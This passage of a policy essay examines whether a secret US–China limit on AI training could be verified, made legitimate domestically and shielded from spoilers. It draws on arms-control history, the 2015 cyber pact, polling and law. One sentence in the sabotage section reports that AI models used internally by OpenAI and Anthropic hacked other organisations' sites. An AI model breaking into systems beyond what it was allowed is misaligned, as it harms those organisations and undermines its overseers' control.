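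### How many people would have to know

The better methods need companies, engineers and inspectors. The table estimates how many people across both countries would have to know that a limit existed. It assumes each country has 20 large data centres, five leading AI companies, and ten firms that make, ship or host chips. The figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

| Method | Readiness | People who would have to know |
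|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | In use, but weak on what chips are doing | 30 |
| Re-running parts of training | Forged records are an unsolved problem | 300 |
| Chip register with spot checks | Needs access and record-keeping more than new technology | 500 |
| On-site inspection | Long practised for nuclear weapons | 500 |
| Sensors and network taps | Needs more research, then manufacture | 1,000 |
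| Security features in chips | Exist, but probably breakable | 2,000 |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready, effectiveness unclear | 20,000 |

The figure includes ten staff at each data centre and 25 inspectors and 25 escorts per country for on-site inspection, and 2,000 employees at each AI company for whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to implement, but these are the least suited to a secret deal, because employees cannot report a breach of a rule that nobody has explained to them.

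Suppose each person who knows the secret has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. With 30 people, the chance of a leak that year is 3 per cent. With 500 people it is 39 per cent, and with 20,000 a leak is almost certain.

Some people could help carry out or verify a secret commitment without knowing about it, as the airmen who dismantled the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did. American analysts presumably study pictures of Chinese data centres anyway. Washington could also demand to know where American chips in China were and call this export control. But that would not help Beijing check data centres in the United States. An AI company whose government told it to stay below a particular amount of compute would also soon guess why.

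If only a few dozen people know about a commitment, governments can use satellites and spies to verify it, but they can hardly use any method that shows what a data centre is computing. This is a serious objection to keeping the terms of any limit on training secret.

### A public limit with private records

Governments can announce a limit and still keep the inspection results confidential. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear forces under published treaties and told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, but neither had to publish what its inspectors saw.

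The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can limit what inspectors learn. Satellites could not reliably track the mobile missiles it banned. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. In the second round, it proposed stationing inspectors at a single production plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both governments knew some violations might go undetected. Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty became possible because each side now thought inspections posed little danger.

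Two countries could publish the limit on AI training they had agreed to, let inspectors check compliance on a trusted cluster, and release only whether each country had passed. Engineers could then talk openly about the rule they were following, while model weights and electricity records stayed private. The public would have to trust two governments that might both prefer to overlook a breach. A neutral inspectorate would help only if each country believed the other had not infiltrated it. The United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

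Suspicion also affects how much checking rivals want. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty can lead rivals to sign arms control agreements. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings choose light monitoring, while those that expected deception choose intensive verification. On AI, the United States and China seem closer to the second group.

### When a government cannot say what it knows

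Suppose an American spy in a Chinese AI company reports a training run above the agreed limit. If the president confronts Xi with the details, Chinese investigators may find the spy. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) studies this problem in nuclear intelligence and argues that states often want to reveal violations they know about but hold back to protect their sources and methods.

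Carnegie and Carson propose an international organisation that can keep secrets. A government gives it evidence confidentially, and the organisation analyses and acts on that evidence without revealing its source. They find that when the International Atomic Energy Agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more with it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The arrangement also gives some influence to the states with the best intelligence services, because they can choose what to share. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both intelligence agencies and inspectors, but considers it critical to verifying arms control.

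Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing violations can weaken a set of rules by showing how often states break them and by making a violation look more threatening to other states. Governments that understand this expose some violations and keep quiet about others.

A private understanding between two leaders makes all this worse, because they have no agency to receive the evidence and a public accusation would reveal the agreement along with the breach. The president could ask Xi to explain activity at a certain site without saying how the Americans knew about it, perhaps after finding a satellite picture that would justify the question. If Xi denied everything, the president could end the deal, tolerate the breach, or risk exposing the spy.

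### The cyber pact of 2015

Obama and Xi once made a promise about conduct that was almost as hard to check as a secret AI commitment. In May 2014, the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing companies' trade secrets. By the summer of 2015, shortly before Xi's state visit, news reports suggested that the United States was ready to sanction Chinese state companies and senior officials. Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat* that Beijing responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate.

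On 25 September 2015 the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. Ordinary spying for national security remained acceptable. Each government published its own list of the visit's results, the White House in *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). The presidents also agreed to a high-level dialogue twice a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, the dialogue would review how quickly and how well each country answered requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Those answers are easier to judge than whether a government has stopped stealing intellectual property.

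The best-known measurements came from FireEye, a private security company. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups that the company suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese interests, and counted 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them at American organisations. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that the same research found more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016.

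This decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pact, so the pact did not start it. FireEye points to three other influences. Xi was reorganising the Chinese military and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends, researchers had publicly exposed Chinese hacking units, and the US government had begun to indict hackers and threaten sanctions. Activity dropped further just before the state visit, possibly because China wanted to avoid embarrassment. Afterwards, 13 of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

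The hackers may also have become better at hiding or turned to other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites a finding by the security company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports another theory, that purely commercial theft may never have been a priority for China's central government, which would then have lost little by giving it up.

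By 2018 several security companies were reporting new attacks on American firms. In November of that year, Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, but also that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since it began, according to the South China Morning Post's *China violating anti-hacking agreement*. Segal and Laskai offer two explanations. Beijing may have planned to move the work from easily detected military hackers to more skilled ones in its Ministry of State Security, with attacks pausing during the transfer. Or it may have meant to keep the promise but seen little reason to after the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese technology companies.

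Violations were hard to prove because the pact banned theft only when it was for commercial advantage. A government could defend stealing navigation software, for example, as military intelligence. Williams notes in *The 'China, Inc.+' Challenge to Cyberspace Norms* that a Chinese law passed less than three months before the pact had defined national security to include "sustainable economic and social development". Under that definition, nearly any theft could count as security work. Kimmel calls the pact short-lived and unenforceable, because neither government trusts the other to judge intent.

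The United States could still watch for violations without China's help because the break-ins happened on American computers, whereas a secret training run would happen on Chinese ones. The pact was also public, so journalists and security firms could compare the number of intrusions with a known promise. If Obama and Xi had kept it private, outsiders could have seen hacking fall and later return, but few would have known that an agreement might be failing.

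### What "Plan A" would have both countries declare

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario for a US–Chinese agreement. It presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments delay the development of AI that far exceeds human ability from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, describes a joint system of AI regulation as essential to the plan.

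Both countries would declare their computing power and open large data centres to monitoring. Each would regulate its own companies and could verify what the other was doing. The interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* argues that this is feasible because about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of a new data centre. If the deal collapsed, each country could use kill switches to destroy computing power the other had built under it. Some new data centres might stand in third countries, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war.

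If the world had 20 million AI chips, the remaining 1 per cent would be 200,000, enough for a large training project if one government could gather them in secret. According to the plan, though, a covert project using smuggled chips would fall too far behind the open ones.

Descriptions of the plan differ on when training would stop. Kimmel mentions a pause by 2029. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), an unsigned summary, describes rapid growth in the early 2030s and a pause in the mid-2030s, when models match human geniuses, so that researchers can work on making them safe. It also says that the verification technology would take one to two years to develop. *A short summary of AI 2040* says that the pause is not meant to be permanent.

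Nobody could run this scheme under a secret agreement. It needs thousands of engineers to install monitoring equipment, and a rival's kill switch in an American data centre would be difficult to hide.

Its critics disagree about whom it would favour. Kimmel thinks that Beijing may see such proposals as a covert way to contain China's rise. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building towards parity rather than negotiating from behind. The AI Futures Project's scenario puts a covert project's chance of victory below 10 per cent and concludes that it would not be worth trying. A reader commenting on the project's blog replies that China could gain anyway, because the agreement would slow America down.

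That objection is only partly right. China's declared projects would slow down too, so a pause would not by itself improve its position. But even a covert project that did not win outright might narrow the gap, or leave China better prepared if the deal broke down, and a government could find that attractive even if the chance of either was small. The plan's figure for victory therefore does not show that cheating would be pointless.

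Semafor reports criticism from other opponents, who want faster AI development and reject the idea that superintelligent AI would inevitably destroy humanity. Supporters of strict limits also concede some of the drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal for training limits backed by chip tracking, acknowledges that its plan would give up America's technological lead and that verification might leak sensitive information, but argues that racing would be more dangerous.

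Kimmel also polled 13 people he knew directly or through referrals. Seven were former US officials with experience of talks with China, and six were involved in Track II work on AI safety. They rated twelve possible topics for official talks. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about almost every topic. The sample is tiny, but the former officials expected much less from talks than Plan A requires.

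## Can a secret agreement be legitimate at home?

Suppose an American president and Xi secretly agreed to limit AI training and found a way to check that both sides complied. American companies would give up profitable work, some medical discoveries might come later, and everyone might be safer from a disaster. Voters would have had no say in the agreement and would not know whom to credit or blame for its effects.

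### The argument over open agreements

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if the principle behind it would fail once made public, because everyone would resist it. This test still allows some secrets, such as the date of a police raid, because most people accept that police may surprise suspects.

A secret AI limit could pass this test, but lying to voters about it could fail. Many Americans might accept the principle "we will hold back our largest training runs while China does the same". They would be less likely to accept "we will hold back our companies while telling voters that we would never do so".

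In January 1918 President Woodrow Wilson called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". The Bolsheviks had recently published secret treaties in which Russia and its allies divided up territory they hoped to win. Wilson soon explained that he objected only to secret agreements, not to private talks that led to public ones, and he did most of his bargaining at the Paris peace conference behind closed doors.

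The political scientist Hans Morgenthau later attacked what he called the "vice of publicity". According to Wanis-St. John's summary, he argued that negotiators with an audience lock themselves into absolute positions. Like Stasavage's argument about posturing, this supports negotiating in private but not keeping the agreed terms secret.

Dennis Thompson's *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) defends some secret policies on democratic grounds. Citizens can openly debate a rule about what the government may keep secret, and for how long, without learning the secrets. They can judge the results once the secrecy ends. Congress could, for instance, let a president keep an AI agreement secret for a year if eight named legislators see the text immediately and everyone sees it when the year ends.

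Later review is a weaker safeguard for AI than for most policies. If the other side cheated for a year, that might decide who leads in the technology, and voters could not reverse the result once they found out. They also could not vote out a president who was already in a final term. Bok's example of legitimate secrecy, which Wanis-St. John discusses, is a government preparing to devalue its currency. That secret ends when the policy begins, whereas a secret limit on AI training would stay hidden while it was in force.

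Secrecy can also change the reasons people give. Simone Chambers argues in *Behind Closed Doors* (2004) that speakers tend to flatter an audience, but that without one they can more easily give reasons that serve a narrow group. If a president consulted only the leading AI companies about a secret limit, those companies might push for rules that mainly hurt their smaller competitors.

### How governments have used secret agreements

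*A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements* (Deeks 2017) argues that secret commitments do not always deserve suspicion. Most of those now public are consistent with the UN Charter, and some advance its purposes. In July 2017, for example, the United States and Russia secretly agreed to keep Iranian-backed fighters out of certain parts of Syria. In secret agreements with its Gulf neighbours in 2013 and 2014, Qatar promised to limit its support for hostile groups.

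This finding can rest only on the agreements that are known. Illegal agreements are the ones that governments have most reason to hide and journalists have most reason to expose, so it is hard to say which way the sample is biased. Deeks also acknowledges that secret agreements have damaged international stability, according to Jotwell, a site where law professors review each other's work.

The *Introduction to the Symposium on Megan Donaldson*, which discusses Donaldson's history of secret treaties, suggests that foreign ministry lawyers help explain why governments do not seem to use such agreements to hide violations of their existing commitments. Deeks (2019), in *Secret Reason-Giving*, similarly argues that having to give each other reasons inside a classified process modestly constrains officials. Neither safeguard applies if two leaders settle something over dinner with only their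 interpreters present, because no lawyer reviews the promise beforehand and no official has to justify it.

Consistency with the Charter is also a low standard, because a president could hide a limit on AI training from Congress and the public without breaking international law.

### Article 102 and the spoken word

Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN Secretariat, which publishes it. The League of Nations had a stricter rule, under which no treaty was binding until it was registered. Under the Charter, an unregistered agreement remains in force, but a state cannot invoke it before any UN body, including the International Court of Justice. *Secret Treaties in International Law and the Faith of States* (Azaria, 2017) confirms that secrecy does not affect an agreement's legal force, and adds that governments may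 use an unpublished agreement to interpret a published one. Two leaders could therefore publish a sentence about "human control" of weapons and define the phrase in a secret letter.

The penalty would hardly matter to the United States or China, because neither accepts the court's general jurisdiction over its disputes and each has a veto in the Security Council.

International law does not always require a commitment to be in writing either. In 1919 the Norwegian foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. Norway later occupied part of the island's east coast, and in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that Ihlen's reply had bound his country. A clear spoken promise from Xi or an American president could also be binding, though the Shenzhen promise on military AI is probably too vague.

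### When a president must tell Congress

In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. Presidents conclude most international agreements without that vote, as executive agreements based on an existing law or treaty or on their own constitutional powers. After a Senate subcommittee uncovered secret commitments to Laos, Thailand and other countries, Congress passed the Case Act of 1972, now called the Case-Zablocki Act. It requires the executive branch to send Congress the text of agreements that are not treaties. In 1978 Congress extended the requirement to spoken agreements, which officials must put in writing.

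Since September 2023, the State Department has had to report monthly and also include some non-binding instruments. An instrument qualifies if it could significantly affect foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing.

| What the leaders conclude | Who in Congress must receive it | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The whole Senate, which must consent | Normally |
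| Binding executive agreement, written or spoken | Party leaders in both houses and the two foreign affairs committees | Within 120 days, unless it is classified |
| Non-binding instrument that matters for foreign policy | The same people | The same rule |
| Non-binding instrument under military or intelligence authority | Nobody, under this act | No |
| Friendly remark without definite terms | Nobody | No |

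If Trump told Xi that no American company would train a model above a stated size before July, and both men meant this to be legally binding, the State Department would have to write it down and report it to Congress. The report could be classified, in which case perhaps a few dozen legislators and their staff would know about the agreement, but the public would not.

If the leaders did not mean to be bound, the duty is less certain. A limit on AI training would clearly matter for foreign policy, but the government's lawyers could argue that a conversation is not an "instrument", or that a promise about military decisions falls under the military exception. A senior opposition member of a foreign affairs committee could ask for the text, but only after hearing of the promise. Bessent made the Shenzhen promise public by talking about it on television.

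The Arms Control and Disarmament Act also gives presidents a reason to call such a promise non-binding. It bars the executive branch from obliging the United States to limit its forces or weapons "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or new legislation, so a binding rule on military AI might have to go through Congress.

The executive branch also decides whether a conversation produced an agreement. The Case-Zablocki Act gives that decision to the secretary of state, who may know nothing about the conversation. Nixon often kept his secretary of state, William Rogers, uninformed about such talks. Less than three months after signing the act, Nixon sent Thieu his first letter promising to retaliate against North Vietnam, and he did not send the correspondence to Congress.

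### Do voters mind secrecy?

*Why So Secretive?* (Myrick 2020) reports three online experiments run in November 2018, each with about 1,000 American adults. Every participant read about two invented foreign crises, one involving a dictator and the other a civil war. In one crisis, the US government told the public that it was helping rebels, and in the other it kept its operation completely secret. Participants rated the government's action from 1 (disapprove strongly) to 7 (approve strongly), then rated it again after learning whether it had worked. The table shows how many points secrecy and success added to or subtracted from these ratings.

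| Experiment | Secrecy, before the result | Secrecy, after the result | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | −0.59 | −0.18 | +1.20 |
| Some learn that over 80 per cent of the public objects | −0.58 | −0.27 | +1.21 |
| Military experts say secrecy makes no difference | −0.89 | −0.50 | +1.19 |

Success mattered about 2.5 to 6.5 times as much as secrecy. Telling people that the public objected lowered approval, but secrecy did not then lower it significantly further. Myrick concludes that Americans prefer openness only weakly and care much more about results.

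An AI agreement may never have a visible result of this kind. People can see when an operation has overthrown a dictator. If a training limit works, no disaster happens, and voters cannot tell whether one would have happened without it. Their views might therefore stay closer to those in the "before" column, where secrecy does more harm. The experiments also concerned covert operations, which people may expect to be secret.

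Myrick (2023) found in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* that American adults generally disliked secret negotiations. They were more willing to accept them if secrecy protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less willing if the government was using secrecy to avoid criticism at home.

In Germany, researchers ran a similar test in July 2017. They asked 2,575 people to rate an imaginary agreement between the European Union and Australia, and varied only what they said about the talks. About 76 per cent of people told nothing about the talks rated an environmental agreement positively. That fell to about 57 per cent, still a majority, among people told that the public had been shut out until the end. For a trade agreement, it fell from 44 to about 36 per cent. In both cases the public could read the terms afterwards, so hiding the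 terms as well would probably reduce support further.

People also judge foreign policy information to be of higher quality when it is secret, according to three experiments in *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014). *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues that anonymous remarks by officials can raise support for military force, because people take them as a sign that the policy is working. A president might therefore win approval for a secret AI deal by having aides hint at it. Voters could not examine what they were approving, so their approval would be a poor substitute for consent.

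### What Americans want on AI

In an AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

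Support for a full pause is much lower when a poll also offers the option of slowing down. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports a September 2026 Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, in which 48 per cent agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing development outright. Agreement was 58 per cent among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 44 per cent among Trump voters. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for what American companies should do, and 30 per cent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47 per cent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it.

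Concern about China makes Americans less sure about slowing AI development. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that Americans are split on slowing down if the country might fall behind. But in an April 2026 survey described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the American lead. The wording may explain the difference, since "stricter rules" sounds milder than slowing down.

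A joint limit would ease that trade-off, because China would slow down too, but only if voters believed it had. An older poll by America's New Majority Project found that 74 per cent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI, including 82 per cent of Republicans and 66 per cent of Democrats. People who want restraint could therefore still reject an agreement unless they had reason to think somebody was checking compliance.

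No comparable Chinese poll about an AI agreement or pause seems to be public, and one would be hard to interpret. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that support for the Party exceeded 90 per cent when they asked directly. Support fell to between 50 and 70 per cent when they used a method that hid each person's answer. Respondents might be just as careful when asked whether their government should restrain a technology it promotes.

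### The senators' letter

On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump's talks with Xi in Washington, 17 Democratic senators wrote to Trump asking him to negotiate a formal agreement on AI. Chris Van Hollen led the letter, and its signers included Maria Cantwell, Elizabeth Warren and Tammy Duckworth. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, the senators wanted shared standards for developing, testing and using frontier models, human control over autonomous systems, and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms".

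IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) adds that the senators asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in AI development to help prevent cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons. They cited American and Soviet arms agreements as proof that rivals can check each other. They also wanted Congress and the companies to keep strengthening safeguards at home in the meantime.

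The letter shows that some legislators would defend an agreement in public, but far too few to approve one. A treaty would need 67 votes if all 100 senators took part, and no Republican signed the letter. Democrats also disagree about what to offer China. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, was pressing Trump at the same time to restrict Chinese access to AI chips. Chip restrictions are compatible with an agreement, but Beijing would probably ask for chips in return for a limit on training.

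### Why hide a popular deal?

The usual argument for secrecy, as in the 1962 missile trade, is that publicity mobilises opponents. But when most voters already want restraint, a president who keeps a limit on AI secret also gives up the support that publicity would bring against organised opponents, and gets no credit for the agreement.

A president might still want to hide an agreed limit, for example because the deal includes chips for China or contradicts years of speeches against international control of AI. In either case, the purpose of secrecy would be to avoid criticism at home. Participants in Myrick's experiment on negotiations found that reason less acceptable than protecting sensitive information or making an agreement more likely. Those two reasons justify closed talks and confidential inspection records, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding the limit itself.

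Public support for a slowdown may be weaker than it appears in polls, because respondents have answered short questions about an idea and nobody has campaigned against a particular text. Opponents of an actual text could point to every concession in it and to the long record of distrust between the two countries. A president who feared this would have a reason to keep the talks closed until the terms were ready, including a way to verify them that could persuade doubtful voters. If the agreement itself stayed secret, the verification could not persuade those voters because they would never hear about it.

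### Who has to consent in China?

Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections, but a secret deal would still need other people's cooperation. Formally, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratifies treaties and important agreements, including political treaties and agreements that conflict with Chinese statutes. The State Council, or cabinet, can approve many others, but a spoken understanding could bypass both bodies.

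In practice the Party leadership would decide. Xi heads the Party, its foreign affairs commission and the military commission. The other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body, would presumably expect to hear about a limit on a technology that Xi has called strategic. Generals, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the heads of AI companies would have to carry it out. They could hardly reject the deal openly, but they could ask for exceptions, report slowly or interpret the limit loosely.

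Chinese law makes secrecy easier. Diplomatic matters can count as state secrets, and so can anything China has promised a foreign country to keep confidential. If the two leaders agreed to keep a binding limit secret, that promise would give Beijing a legal reason to hide it. American law would still require the State Department to inform some members of Congress.

Beijing has had an agreement with secret terms since September 2018, when it signed a provisional agreement with the Vatican on appointing Catholic bishops in China. Both sides announced the agreement but never published the text. They have renewed it three times, most recently in October 2024 for four years, and it remained in force after Pope Francis died in 2025. In November 2022 the Vatican complained that Chinese authorities had installed a bishop in a way that violated the agreement. Chinese Catholics could not check this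 because they had never seen the rules for choosing their bishops.

A more damaging exposure came in 1919. The previous September, the government in Beijing had secretly agreed to Japanese terms on railways in Shandong, where Japan had seized German holdings during the war. Japan revealed the agreement at the Paris peace conference, which weakened China's case for recovering the territory. When news arrived that Japan would keep the German rights, students marched in Beijing on 4 May. The protests spread, the government dismissed three officials the protesters blamed, and China refused to sign the Treaty of Versailles. The Communist Party traces its origins to that movement, so its leaders know how the public can see a secret concession to a foreign power.

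Xi controls the press far more tightly than that government did, and censors could remove most discussion of a leaked AI deal. But they could not stop foreign newspapers from reporting it or senior Party members from reading the reports. The damage would depend on the deal's terms. Xi already says publicly that AI must remain under human control, so he could present a leaked promise about military decisions as Chinese policy that the Americans had accepted. He would find it much harder to explain a secret training limit that kept China behind the United States, particularly while Washington was still restricting chip sales.

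## Who could wreck a private understanding on AI, and does secrecy stop them?

Officials can ruin an agreement without opposing it in public, by reporting late or repeatedly asking for exceptions. Some of the agreement's loudest critics, meanwhile, may have no power over it. Secrecy protects an agreement much better from its critics than from the people who have to carry it out.

### Types of spoiler and their remedies

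In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, a study of civil wars first published in 1997, Stedman (2000) sorts spoilers by their goals and how firmly they hold them.

| Type | What it wants | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Something definite, such as safety for its followers or a share of power | Inducement: meet the demand, if the other parties can live with it | RENAMO, a rebel movement in Mozambique, won costly concessions from the UN, then disarmed and entered parliament |
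| Greedy | More when gains look cheap, less when they look expensive | Socialisation: set standards of conduct, then reward and punish consistently | UNITA in Angola lost an election in 1992 and went back to war, and mediators kept offering it inducements |
| Total | All the power, whatever the cost | Defeat it, or let the "departing train" leave without it | The Khmer Rouge boycotted Cambodia's election, which went ahead anyway |

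Stedman also separates inside spoilers, who sign an agreement and then quietly fail to carry it out, from outside spoilers, who attack it openly. Acting against one spoiler can help another. In Rwanda, the UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless the president carried out the peace accords he had signed. The threat pressured him but also encouraged extremists outside the accords, who wanted the peacekeepers gone and went on to commit genocide.

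An AI company that will accept inspectors once its model weights are secure would be a limited spoiler, while one that wants a new exemption whenever a rival releases a model would be a greedy spoiler. They are hard to tell apart, because a company that keeps inspectors out for a week may be guarding its weights, holding out for better terms or hiding a training run.

The theory needs some adjusting for AI. Stedman's spoilers use violence, but the broader definition in *Peace building and spoilers* covers anyone, including governments, who actively tries to hinder or delay a settlement. Stedman was also advising outside custodians such as the UN. A deal between Washington and Beijing would have no custodian, so each leader would have to manage the spoilers at home. Finally, Stedman says spoilers exist only after the parties have publicly committed themselves, but somebody can wreck a secret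 agreement without knowing that it exists.

### How sabotage works

*Sabotaging the Peace* (Kydd and Walter, 2002) uses a game-theoretic model to explain why bombings sometimes end a peace process, even though a single bombing rarely does enough damage to end one by itself. In the model, moderates on two sides are negotiating, and neither side is sure it can trust the other. When extremists from one side attack, the targeted side asks why the moderates on the extremists' side did not stop them. The attack suggests that those moderates did not want to stop it if they look strong enough to have done so, but it reveals little about their intentions if they look weak. Extremists are therefore most likely to succeed when the moderates on their own side look strong.

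Suppose Trump and Xi have privately agreed to limit AI training for six months. In the third month, American intelligence discovers a training run above the limit at a Chinese company. Xi did not approve it, and the company only wanted to get ahead of a domestic rival, but American officials do not know either fact.

In an example with invented numbers, Washington put the chance that Xi was sincere at 70 per cent before the discovery. If he was insincere, Washington had a 50 per cent chance of seeing such a run by now. If he was sincere, that chance depended on how well he controls Chinese companies.

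| Xi's control over companies, as Washington sees it | Chance of such a run if Xi is sincere | Chance that Xi is sincere, after the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5% | 19% |
| Weak | 30% | 58% |

The first result is 0.7 × 0.05 / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5), or about 0.19. If Washington wants at least even odds that Xi is sincere, it abandons the deal when it thinks he has strong control over the companies and keeps it when it thinks his control is weak. But a leader who cannot control the companies is also a less useful partner.

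American officials probably see Xi's control as strong, so one disobedient Chinese company could do a lot of harm. Beijing has growing reason to see American control as strong too. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the administration used export controls to keep two Anthropic models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to restrict the release of another. After that, Xi would find it harder to believe a president who told him that an American company had disobeyed.

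A leaked model could cause the same trouble. If the two leaders had promised to withhold dangerous models and an employee of an American company posted one online, Beijing would have to guess whether Washington had allowed it. Trouble may also arise without a saboteur. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were using internally had hacked other organisations' sites. If such a model broke into a Chinese network, investigators there could easily mistake it for an attack by the American government. A warning sent through the incident channel before the Chinese found the intrusion would be some evidence of good faith.

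Secrecy gives a private understanding only partial protection. A saboteur who has not heard of a deal cannot time a breach to destroy it, but a company that has not heard of a limit may exceed it innocently. The leader then has no good way to show that the breach was unauthorised. The obvious way is to punish the company publicly, which is difficult when the rule is secret.

### Who can object and who can refuse

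Whose cooperation the leaders need depends on what they have promised.

| Actor | What it could do | When the deal needs its help |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Hold hearings, ban chip sales, withhold money | When a limit needs a law, a budget or a treaty vote |
| Militaries and intelligence agencies | Leak, or interpret a rule narrowly | For any promise about weapons, and for monitoring |
| Trade and industry ministries | Issue new chip rules, or sit on orders | When the deal involves chips or company licences |
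| Leading AI companies | Report late, train abroad, lobby | For incident reports and training limits |
| Chip makers | Lobby for exports, resist monitoring features | For tracking chips |
| Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download | Publish a model that nobody can recall | For keeping dangerous models from terrorists and criminals |
| Allies | Publicise the deal, refuse to match it | When they make chips or host large data centres |
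| Other states | Campaign against it, host training | When they host large data centres |

A hotline for reporting AI incidents needs the cooperation of a few officials and the companies that would notice an incident. Almost everyone else could object to it but not stop it. A limit on training needs the cooperation of most of the actors in the table, and several of them could defeat it by doing nothing.

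The US Commerce Department showed in 2026 how an agency can obstruct a president. Officials suspected Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump approved action against suspected diversions in May, in August and again on 5 November. According to its sources, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick delayed the action each time. In the Oval Office, he warned that the measures would start a trade war. After Trump had decided, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back".

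The six sources who described Bessent confronting Lutnick are unnamed, and a Commerce spokesperson denied that he had. But Bessent also complained on the record that the Treasury, Defense and State departments all wanted restrictions on Megaspeed while "Commerce has the pen", according to Rogelberg's *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (2026). The allegations against Megaspeed are unproven, and Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists no public charges or court filings.

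The Lutnick episode suggests that an order from the president can wait for months in the department with the legal power to carry it out. Several cabinet members knew about this order and pushed for it, and a secret order would have fewer people to do so. Lutnick was resisting a measure against China, so the episode is not evidence that he would oppose an AI agreement with it.

Forcing chip makers to accept an agreement would be risky. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, returned to the job in November after resigning, the company's shares rose 31.5 per cent and the S&P 500 rose 4.7 per cent (Averre, 2026, *Jensen Huang Faces Congress. Can Washington Afford to Take Him On?*). Few presidents would lightly confront a company that moves the whole stock market, and Huang also has Trump's personal backing. But Nvidia wants to sell to China, so it might support an agreement that exchanged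 chips for restraint. That would make it a limited spoiler, or a greedy one if it kept asking for more.

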